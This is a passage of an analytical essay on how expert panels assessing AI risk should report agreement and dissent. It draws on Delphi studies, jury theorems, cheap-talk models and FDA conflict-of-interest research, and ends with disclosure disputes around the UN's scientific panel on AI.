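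In September 2008, Pfeffer and colleagues published what RealClimate (2008) described as the first paper to really try to set limits on the missing contribution. The paper used rough calculations for the glaciers that carry ice to the sea. A later IPCC report included an extreme projection for Antarctica, but according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), a Dartmouth College study found that the rapid collapse it depends on is highly unlikely this century. So including an extreme figure can also mislead people, especially if they can't see how many experts believe it.

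An AI panel could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. Its members might agree on the likely cost of AI fraud but not on the chance of a catastrophe. If the report gives a figure for fraud and only a sentence about catastrophe, newspapers will print the figure. It would be safer to put "members' estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, no agreement" in the same table.

### Does discussion make a panel more accurate?

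Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question.

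When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's average (a geometric mean, because a few students gave enormous estimates) didn't get significantly closer to the truth. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Even so, the students became more confident. An expert panel could converge in the same way and report this as progress.

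*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports a more encouraging result for discussion. Students in Philadelphia gave an estimate, discussed it in an online chat for 90 seconds with a group of eight to ten, then gave a second estimate privately. The second estimates were significantly more accurate for 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any. When students discussed the Earth's circumference, for example, the median error fell from about 20,000 miles to between 7,000 and 10,000.

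One likely explanation for the difference is that the students in Philadelphia could exchange reasons, while those in Zurich saw only numbers. Another is that Gürçay and colleagues measured how wrong each person was, while Lorenz and colleagues measured how wrong the group's average was.

Suppose that the right answer is 100 and three people guess 40, 80 and 120. Their average is 80. If they talk and all settle on 80, the average person's error falls from 33 to 20, but the group's average is still 80. The right answer is also no longer within the range of their guesses. A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use describes the general case:

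(error of the group's average)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

In this example, the average squared error of the individual estimates falls from 1,467 before the discussion to 400 after it, while the variance of the estimates falls from 1,067 to 0. The squared error of the group's mean is the difference between the two, so it stays at 400. People can therefore become more accurate individually just by moving towards each other, without the group learning anything.

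Whether discussion improves the group's average seems to depend on where the members start. In a mathematical model, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence helps only if the initial average is far from the truth, and that it usually makes the result worse. (Schweitzer was also one of the Zurich researchers.)

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Social influence was more likely to improve a group's estimate if most of the first estimates were low and a few were very high. Extreme guesses can shift a simple average a lot, and discussion can reduce their weight.

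Estimates of AI catastrophe are often skewed in this way. In panel D, one member's answer of 30% pulled the mean well above the median. Discussion might correct that member's mistake, or it might silence the only person who had noticed something important. The researchers could tell which had happened in the experiments because the questions had known answers, but a panel making forecasts for 2100 has no known answers to check against.

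### Why ratings converge in a Delphi study

When Delphi ratings converge, the members may have learned something, given in to the majority or left. There is some evidence for each explanation.

In some studies, people clearly learn from each other. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups mostly made better judgements than people working independently or in ordinary discussions. They also cite a 1974 experiment in which groups that saw both reasons and statistics were more accurate than groups that saw only statistics. In early Delphi experiments, how far people moved between rounds depended on their distance from both the true answer and the group's median. If they had simply been copying the group, only the distance from the median should have mattered.

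Feedback can also change the result when the question has no right answer. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports trials run inside three Delphi studies on surgery. Patients and health professionals rated the importance of items such as the outcomes a clinical trial should measure. Before the second round, half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings, shown separately.

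Patients and professionals who saw feedback from both groups agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of the items, compared with 65% to 82% for those who saw only their own group's feedback. The patients may have learned what surgeons care about, or they may have deferred to them. Either way, the organisers' choice of feedback affected the results, because 3% to 22% of items, depending on the study, passed with one kind and failed with the other.

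Showing experts only the group's average probably makes them conform more. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people follow others substantially more when they see the average than when they see individual estimates. Saeri and colleagues showed their AI experts charts of everyone's ratings, which seems the better choice.

Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure completely. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, warn that members can still see which way the majority is leaning and move towards it. An older and harsher review, *Delphi Critique*, described the results of the method as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". This is a fair warning about studies that show members the numbers without the reasons, but it goes too far as a general verdict, given the studies in which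 Delphi groups were more accurate.

Experts who drop out of a study can change a label even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 experts start a study and 28 (70%) accept a statement. If two supporters and six opponents then drop out, 26 of the remaining 32 (81%) accept it, which is enough for "consensus" at an 80% threshold.

Losing eight of 40 is 20%, only slightly more than in some real studies. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, mentions a study that lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between two rounds. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. It is unclear how often this happens, because researchers usually didn't consider why people had dropped out, according to Schifano and Niederberger.

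The organisers of an AI panel can check whether dissenters dropped out by comparing the last ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who stayed. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* describes plans to make this comparison and to invite everyone to the second round, whether or not they completed the first. To separate learning from conformity, the organisers could ask everyone who changes a rating whether a new argument persuaded them or they were mainly deferring to the majority. The answers won't be perfectly honest, but they will be more reliable than guesses based on the ratings.

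### Ways to record dissent

Members who still disagree at the end can put their disagreement on record in several ways:

- A footnote is attached to the sentence that the member rejects. It is easy to find, but there is little room for reasons, and people who quote the sentence will usually drop it.
- A minority statement is a separate text in which one or more members explain their position. It can contain a full argument, but many readers won't get that far.
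- A named reservation lists the members who don't accept a particular finding. Readers can look up what those members know about the subject and whom they work for. But a junior researcher, or someone whose employer likes the finding, may prefer to keep quiet.

A panel can combine some of the advantages by describing the dissenters without naming them and putting their reason beside the label. For the blackout statement, it could write: "Consensus (10 of 12 accept). Both grid engineers disagree, because they expect operators to restore power within hours." On such a small panel, everyone will know who the engineers are, so they should approve the wording first.

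According to Bommasani, IPCC reports can describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. If panel members know they can record an objection, they have less reason to insist on weakening the main sentence. Nasa and colleagues want researchers to report lasting disagreement as carefully as consensus, since such disagreement often shows where more research is needed.

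In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere proposed that 15 to 20 independent experts agree on a report by consensus and include every credible position on an issue (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). A council of 40 member states would review the report. Any member state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text would require a two-thirds vote, or 27 votes if all 40 took part.

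Under this procedure, governments would find it much harder to weaken the report than under the IPCC's. A government that disliked a sentence about its AI industry could object in a footnote, but it would need 26 allies to change the sentence. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations countries can make when joining a treaty. They chose majority voting partly because AI changes fast and the panel would have to publish every year.

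The plan also has weaknesses. The final report would need the same majority, so 14 states could block it and might demand weaker wording in return for their votes. 27 states could also overrule the experts on a question of fact, and the experts would then need their own footnote. A government's footnote also doesn't show whether its scientists disagree with the finding or its ministers consider it inconvenient.

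Morse and colleagues would also let two other councils, one for industry and one for civil society, add footnotes, but only if all of a council's members agreed. A single company could therefore block a footnote that every other company wanted, so the lack of an industry footnote wouldn't show that the industry accepted the findings.

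## What agreement tells a reader when members have different stakes

A panel member's stake is anything they stand to gain or lose from what the panel says, whether money, a job, research funding, a reputation or a cause. An agreement label counts every member equally, whatever their stake. An engineer who agrees that their own company's AI product is dangerous counts the same as a consultant who agrees and sells protection against that danger. But the engineer's answer is probably better evidence, because the engineer had a reason not to give it.

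A likelihood ratio measures how strong one answer is as evidence. For an acceptance, it is the chance that a member accepts a statement if it is true, divided by the chance that they accept it if it is false. Suppose a member with no stake would accept the statement "This system poses a serious risk" 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 73%. If the member rejects the statement, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the reader should drop from 50% to 22%.

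If 12 such members judge independently, and nine accept and three reject, the reader can multiply all 12 ratios. The product is about 159, which would raise the reader's probability from 50% to over 99%. This result depends almost entirely on the members' judgments being independent.

### Independent opinions and shared ones

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved the first "jury theorem". The theorem assumes that the members of a group judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right, above 50%. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, in a group of 41 about 90%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

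A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the sense that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If all the members rely on one study, like the 12 in the earlier example, adding more members who rely on it doesn't make the majority more reliable. When members share their sources in discussion, each knows more, but their opinions then depend on the same sources.

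A shared stake can have the same effect as shared evidence. If five members own shares in the same company, they may all be too quick to believe good news about it.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when sources make similar errors. If *n* experts give numerical estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the experts are worth only this many independent ones:

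n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 12 members and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Adding members barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Correlation between errors | 12 members are worth | 40 members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula is for estimates such as probabilities, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation on an AI panel, but it is often high elsewhere. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this correlation may be harmless, since two perfect forecasters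 would always agree. In the paper's own model, how far experts agree depends most on how closely the pieces of information they use are related.

Ignoring the correlation can be expensive. INSEAD Knowledge describes a test in which researchers combined experts' forecasts to decide how much stock a business should order. Many existing methods produced overconfident forecasts. A method that allowed for the correlation produced cautious ones, and in some cases it raised expected profits by more than 20%.

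Mixing stakes on a panel can make members' errors less correlated, which is a good argument for doing it. Suppose six members work for AI developers and six for safety charities, and that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups. The 12 members then provide as much information as about 3.4 independent ones, nearly twice as many as if they all came from the same group.

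### When unanimity is too good to be true

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one if something may have gone wrong with the whole panel. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this with police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They use rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in 100 is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, perhaps because he is the only one who resembles the description.

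If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness sees the line-up, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when three witnesses all pick him. It falls to about 53% when 12 out of 12 pick him, because 12 witnesses with such poor memories would hardly ever all agree unless the line-up was faulty.

The same thing can happen on an AI panel. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the organisers picked only people who already believed the statement, and that such people accept it 95% of the time whether or not it is true. Otherwise, the 12 members are independent and have no stake, with the same 80% and 30% as before. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each result:

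| Members who accept | If the panel is certainly independent | If there is a 10% chance that it was packed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 of 12 | 159 | 70 |
| 10 of 12 | about 1,500 | 26 |
| 11 of 12 | about 14,000 | 6 |
| 12 of 12 | about 129,000 | 2 |

If there is a small risk that the panel was packed, nine acceptances are the best evidence, and unanimity is weaker evidence than the vote of a single member with no stake.

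Panels can also be unanimous because the evidence is clear. Informed people all accept that AI systems can write working software, for example, so unanimity on that point is no reason to suspect the organisers. If the evidence were so clear that independent members would accept a true statement 99% of the time, the ratio for unanimity in the table would rise from 2 to about 16. Unanimity is most suspicious when the question usually divides experts.

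The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried most capital cases before 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues think the rule made statistical sense, although they warn that real judges talk to each other, so their exact curves are unlikely to be right. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains the rule as a defence against rulers who control the court. Judges under a ruler's control all vote to convict, so a single vote to acquit suggests that the court was free. In Dewan's model, even a one-in-a-million chance of such control makes 22 votes to convict stronger evidence of guilt than 23.

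People who knew about such a rule could exploit it. A judge in Dewan's model who is convinced that the defendant is guilty may vote to acquit to prevent unanimity. If governments began to distrust unanimous AI panels, organisers could invite one harmless dissenter. A dissent is reassuring only if the dissenter gives reasons that the others had to answer.

### Four ways a stake acts

A stake can bias what a member sincerely believes. An engineer who has spent three years building a system may look hard for flaws in tests that make it seem dangerous and accept reassuring ones at once. Her vote would be honest, so a secret ballot would not change it. A campaigner who has spent three years warning about the same system may make the opposite mistake. Having both of them judge the quality of each test before they see its results might help.

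A stake can also change what a member says without changing what they believe. The engineer may privately think the system is dangerous but vote against the statement to protect her job. A secret ballot does help in this case, as long as her employer can't work out how she voted.

A member's stake can be something other than money, such as a dislike of being seen to disagree. In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) model a person with this dislike who has information to share with a listener. The person shares only part of what they know, and that part tends to confirm the initial view of whichever of the two is more confident. If panels work like this, a member who talks to a very confident professor may mention mostly the evidence that fits the professor's opinion.

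Stakes also affect who joins the panel. Suppose a field has 100 experts, half of whom think a system is dangerous, and the organisers invite them all. Of the worried experts, 40% agree to take part because they care about the result, but only 10% of the others think it is worth their time. The panel has 20 worried members and five unworried ones. If they all vote honestly, 80% accept the statement that the system is dangerous, which is a consensus by a common threshold, although the field is evenly split. The organisers could ask those who decline for a one-word answer to the main question and publish the totals.

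Finally, a stake can keep opponents of a statement silent, which inflates the share of members who accept it, just as it does when opponents drop out of a Delphi study. For example, two opponents may say nothing because they are applying for a grant from the panel's funder. Other members may have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss what they know. A reader sees only that these members abstained. A panel could let members choose between "I don't know", "I have a conflict of interest" and "I am not free to answer", and publish the number who gave each reason.

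### The same count with different weights

The next table adds two members with opposite stakes to the example of the system that may pose a serious risk. One, like the engineer whose employer sells the system, would lose if the panel accepted the statement. The other, like the consultant who sells protection against the system, would gain. The percentages are illustrative.

| Member | Accepts if it is true | Accepts if it is false | Likelihood ratio if they accept | A reader at 50% moves to, if they accept | A reader at 50% moves to, if they reject |
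|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 22% |
| Loses by it | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 34% |
| Gains by it | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |

The engineer would hardly ever accept the statement that the system is dangerous if it were false, so her acceptance is strong evidence of danger. Her refusal is much weaker evidence of safety, because she would refuse half the time even if the system were dangerous. The consultant accepts most such statements, so his acceptance is weak evidence of danger, but if he rejects this one, the system is probably safe.

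Identical vote counts can therefore carry very different weight. Suppose that three members vote and all three accept, so that the label is "unanimity". If they all gain by the statement, the combined ratio is about 4, and a reader at 50% should move to 80%. With three members who have no stake it is 19, which takes the reader to 95%. With three who lose by it, the ratio is 1,000. (This assumes that they are independent. Three engineers from the same company may not be.)

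The ratio of 10 depends heavily on the guess that the engineer would accept a false statement only 5% of the time. If that figure were 20%, the ratio would be 2.5, slightly lower than for a member with no stake. Researchers have measured how conflicts of interest affect opinions in fields such as medicine, but nobody can give a reliable figure for one engineer on one AI panel.

Readers can also be wrong about which conclusion a member's stake favors. An AI company might lose customers if a panel called its system dangerous. But it might also benefit, because "dangerous" can sound like "powerful" to investors, or because strict rules would be harder for smaller rivals to afford. A reader who gave the company's admission a likelihood ratio of 10 would then be overestimating its strength as evidence, because the ratio would be closer to 1.6.

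So a panel should not multiply votes by weights of this kind and publish the result as if it were a measurement. It can instead give readers the information they need to adjust for members' stakes themselves, for example by writing "Consensus (10 of 12 accept, including all three members who work for AI developers)."

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert with a stake advising someone who knows about that stake. The expert can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it, a setting economists call "cheap talk". The paper proves that when the two want somewhat different things, the expert can't credibly pass on an exact figure, only a range that contains it.

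*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of later experiments, describes a simple version that works well for AI. Suppose an expert knows how risky a system is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator knows only that every level is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match the risk, while the expert wants them 0.1 stricter.

If the regulator took the expert's figures at face value, an expert who knew that the risk was 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would see this coming and subtract 0.1, so the expert would add more, and soon no exact figure would be believable. But the expert can still credibly say whether the risk is below or above 0.3:

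- If the expert says "below 0.3", the regulator assumes the middle of that range and sets the rules at 0.15.
- If the expert says "above 0.3", the regulator sets them at 0.65.
- An expert who knows that the risk is exactly 0.3 wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so neither answer is better for them.
- An expert who knows that the risk is lower prefers 0.15, and one who knows that it is higher prefers 0.65, so both have a reason to tell the truth.

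If the expert wanted rules only 0.02 stricter than the regulator did, they could credibly distinguish five levels of risk, but if they wanted rules 0.25 stricter or more, the regulator would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the expert can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and the expert's advice tells the regulator nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

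*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the model in a laboratory. The theory correctly predicted that messages would become less informative as the two sides' preferences moved apart, but the exact equilibrium the researchers expected did not explain the results.

The model suggests that a more detailed scale of labels won't make a panel more informative when its members have a stake in the outcome. If they are known to favour strict rules, readers may discount "very high risk" and "high risk" until they mean the same thing. It would help more to choose members whose interests are closer to the public's, or to publish evidence that readers can check instead of relying on the panel's word.

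Real experts also have reasons to be honest that the model leaves out. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that their survey ignores many psychological and moral motives, such as the shame people feel about lying. Experts have reputations to protect too, although this matters less for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year.

### Voting strategically

Members may have a reason to vote against their own evidence even if none has a selfish motive. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can give jurors such a reason.

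Suppose you are on a panel of 12 whose members each test a system privately. Each test is right 70% of the time, and before the tests the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Your test finds no danger. If the panel needs unanimity to issue a warning, your vote makes a difference only if the other 11 all accept the warning. If they accept it because their tests found danger, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 that the system is dangerous, even counting your test. So it makes sense to accept the warning despite your result. But the others may reason in the same way, and then a unanimous vote no longer shows what the tests found.

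A lower threshold weakens this incentive. If ten acceptances are enough, your vote matters only when exactly nine others accept. Nine tests then point to danger and three do not, so the odds of danger are about 160 to 1. If seven are enough, your vote matters only when exactly six others accept. The other tests are then evenly split, so you have no reason to ignore your own.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. As the theory predicts, when conviction required unanimity, a large fraction of the participants voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted group decisions less well. It implies that juries convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule, but the groups in the experiment convicted fewer.

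The theory also leaves out much of what real juries do. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. When jurors who want the same verdict can tell each other what they have noticed, they don't need to infer it from a hypothetical vote. But Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that the unanimity rule does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

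Expert panels can avoid most of this problem by publishing the vote count. A juror's vote usually matters only if it changes the verdict, but a panel member's vote always changes the published count, for example from 10 of 12 to 11 of 12, so members have less reason to vote as if everyone else had already agreed. Members should also share their test results before they vote.

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model all want the right verdict. When panel members have different stakes, a unanimity rule also gives each of them a veto. An employee of one AI company could block a warning that the other 11 members support, and the published label would be the same as if the panel had found the evidence weak.

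### Objections to discounting by stake

Panel members with a stake often know things that others don't. An engineer at an AI developer may have watched a system fail in tests that her company never published, while a professor with no stake may have seen only what the company made public. If readers discount everyone who works for a developer, they may ignore the panel's best-informed members.

This objection is right about knowledge, and the likelihood ratios can take it into account. Suppose another engineer knows the system well enough and is honest enough to accept the statement 90% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Her refusal would then cut the odds to about a ninth of their previous value. A refusal from the member with no stake cuts them only to about two-sevenths. So a refusal by someone who stands to lose from a statement is weak evidence only if that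 stake often stops the person from accepting true statements.

A reader can't tell an honest engineer from an evasive one, because both say "I've seen the tests, and it's fine." A panel can address this by asking to see the tests. If the engineer shows them to the other members, they can judge the results themselves, and her motive hardly matters. If her company refuses to let her, readers have some reason to suspect that the results are bad, although the company may also be protecting trade secrets or details that would help attackers.

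Everyone on a panel has some stake. An academic critic of the AI industry may have built a career on saying that its claims are exaggerated. A safety advocate's organisation may raise more money when people are frightened. Government scientists work for ministers who want investment. A retired professor may not want to admit that a famous paper was wrong. If readers discount only company employees, they will favour the other groups' views.

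Some stakes are larger than others. Someone with a million dollars in a company's shares has more to lose than someone who once criticised it in a newspaper. Agreement can be very informative when panel members have opposite stakes. Most of the evidence then comes from the member who votes against their own interest, such as an engineer who accepts that a system is dangerous or a safety advocate who accepts that it is safe.

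A report could show this by counting the groups separately, as in "Consensus (10 of 12 accept: 3 of 4 from AI developers, 3 of 4 from safety organisations, 4 of 4 others)." On a small panel, separate counts may reveal how individuals voted, so members would have to agree to them in advance. The panel would also have to decide which group each member belongs to, and some people move back and forth between safety charities and AI companies.

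A more worrying objection is that discounting experts' views because of their motives encourages people to attack the experts instead of answering them. Almost every expert has taken a consulting fee or a grant at some point. A minister who dislikes a finding could search the members' declarations of interest for the two or three most embarrassing and use them as an excuse to ignore the report. Experts who expect this may refuse to join panels, and the most experienced will usually have the most to declare.

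Motives matter when a reader has to take somebody's word for something, as with a bare vote, but not when the reader can check the argument. If the consultant points out that a safety test left out the most common kind of attack, he may have noticed the gap only because he sells protection against that attack, but his income doesn't affect whether the gap exists.

Readers can guard against their own bias by deciding how much to discount a member's vote because of a stake before they see how that member voted. A reader who would have quoted the consultant's vote if he had called the system safe should not dismiss it because he called the system dangerous.

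## Conflicts of interest on panels: evidence and remedies

A conflict of interest is a stake that creates a real risk of bias in a particular task, such as voting on a statement. Nobody seems to have measured how much such conflicts change votes on AI panels. Medical researchers have measured this effect on advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside experts vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. Members declare their ties to drug companies, and the FDA publishes transcripts of the meetings, so anyone can compare members' ties with their votes.

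### How much financial ties change votes

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, has reviewed conflicts of interest in medical advice, including advice from these committees. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies that compared advice from people with and without conflicts. Advice from people with financial conflicts was 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If half of the unconflicted documents recommended a treatment, about 63% of the conflicted ones would.

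The ratio for advisory committees alone was 1.20, and the interval (0.99 to 1.45) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. None of the four sources gave a clear result by itself, and the reviewers hadn't planned to combine them. The reviewers also warn that 15 of the 21 studies may have compared unlike things, such as different drugs for different patients. Companies with good drugs may also hire more experts, in which case some of the favourable advice was correct.

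Pham-Kanter (2014), the largest single study in this area, analysed 15,739 individual votes by 1,379 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties votes for the sponsor (the company behind the drug) with the odds for a member without them. The last column of the table converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that 65% of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

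| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share who would vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 68% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 73% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 90% |

Ties to several companies made surprisingly little difference. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release about the study, members who took fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were even less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. An expert who works for many companies may have little to gain from pleasing any one of them. If the same is true in AI, a consultant to five developers could be less biased than a consultant to one, despite having a longer list of conflicts.

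Other studies found little or no effect. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings and found no significant link between ties and votes. But only 33 of the votes came from members with ties to the sponsor. Their odds ratio was 1.18, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.39, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as Pham-Kanter's 1.49, or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

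Khan and colleagues also cite two studies of other FDA meetings that found no association. Stricter rules may be part of the reason. On the committee they studied, the share of votes cast by members with any conflict fell from 32% in 1996–2000 to 6.5% in 2011–2015, and no member had a tie to a sponsor from 2006 onwards.

Even a modest bias can change a label when the vote is close. Suppose 12 members vote independently, each with a 65% chance of accepting a statement, and nine acceptances count as consensus. The panel then has a 35% chance of reaching consensus. That chance rises to 43% if four of the members have an ordinary exclusive tie, and to 60% if those four sit on the sponsor's advisory boards.

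AI panels may have stronger conflicts than any of these studies measured. Since a 2007 law, the FDA has generally disqualified panel members who have more than $50,000 in financial interests that the meeting could affect, counting those of a spouse or minor child. A senior employee of a leading AI company would presumably exceed that limit with a few months' salary.

### What happens when a panel excludes people

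One remedy is to keep conflicted experts off the panel. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) describes what happened after Congress effectively did this to the FDA's drug committees. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval. If the excluded experts had been voting to please drug companies, one would expect members to have become less likely to vote for approval.

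The same study found that the effect of conflicts depends on how they are defined. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Expertise predicted members' votes better than money did, perhaps because the experts who knew a disease best were also more aware of the flaws in new drugs for it.

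This doesn't show that exclusion always fails, but an AI panel could run into the same problem. If it excludes everyone who has worked with a leading developer, it may lose the members best able to spot a badly designed safety test. The remaining members might then accept a reassuring statement more easily.

A milder rule requires most members to have no conflicts. Organisations that write medical guidelines often have this rule but don't always follow it. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, 41 organisations reported having this rule, and 25 of them produced at least one guideline in which most committee members disclosed ties to industry.

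### Ties that nobody declares

These rules all depend on people declaring their interests. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts. Only one guideline included a statement about conflicts, which covered three of its four authors. The problem extends beyond Denmark. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts they hadn't disclosed.

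Financial ties to a company are especially easy to miss when they run through another organisation. The patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees rarely take money from drug companies themselves. But *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug-company funding. At 11% of the meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

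Representatives often didn't disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA's form does little to encourage disclosure. The relevant section is titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz's study shows how common such ties are but not how much harm they do, because it did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote.

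The same thing can happen on an AI panel when a professor's institute or a campaigner's charity depends on a donor who has also invested in an AI company. Either member could truthfully write, "I have received no money from AI developers."

### The dispute over the UN panel

Members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations, must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. But the public couldn't see individual declarations when the panel published its first report. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving the amounts or conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but thought readers needed details of each member's interests.

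Disclosure can help readers judge the article itself. A note below it states that the publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can therefore see that the publisher ran criticism of an arrangement involving one of its own funders, which makes the criticism a little more credible.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

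A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and it is harder to tell which way it would bias a panel member. An investor might want the panel to call the company's products safe, while a donor who supports the company because it promises to be careful might want the panel to call AI dangerous. A useful declaration would therefore name the funder, what the funder has invested in, and how much of the member's salary or research budget the funder pays.

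Some members' direct ties are public. SpaceDaily's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) reported in February that the members included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. That role also gives him a stake, though a different one from that of a company employee.

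The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Barral, who works at Google, as saying at an event in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, objected to talk of killer robots, and Bengio called for a rational global discussion that includes the severity of the risks. Since three people with such different stakes all asked for calmer language, it is hard to attribute Barral's view to Barral's employer.

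Governments also have stakes in the panel's work. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the panel. Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The United Nations states that it doesn't review or approve the findings and that its secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. This would give the panel more freedom than the IPCC has over its summaries, but it wouldn't remove any loyalty a member has to a government.

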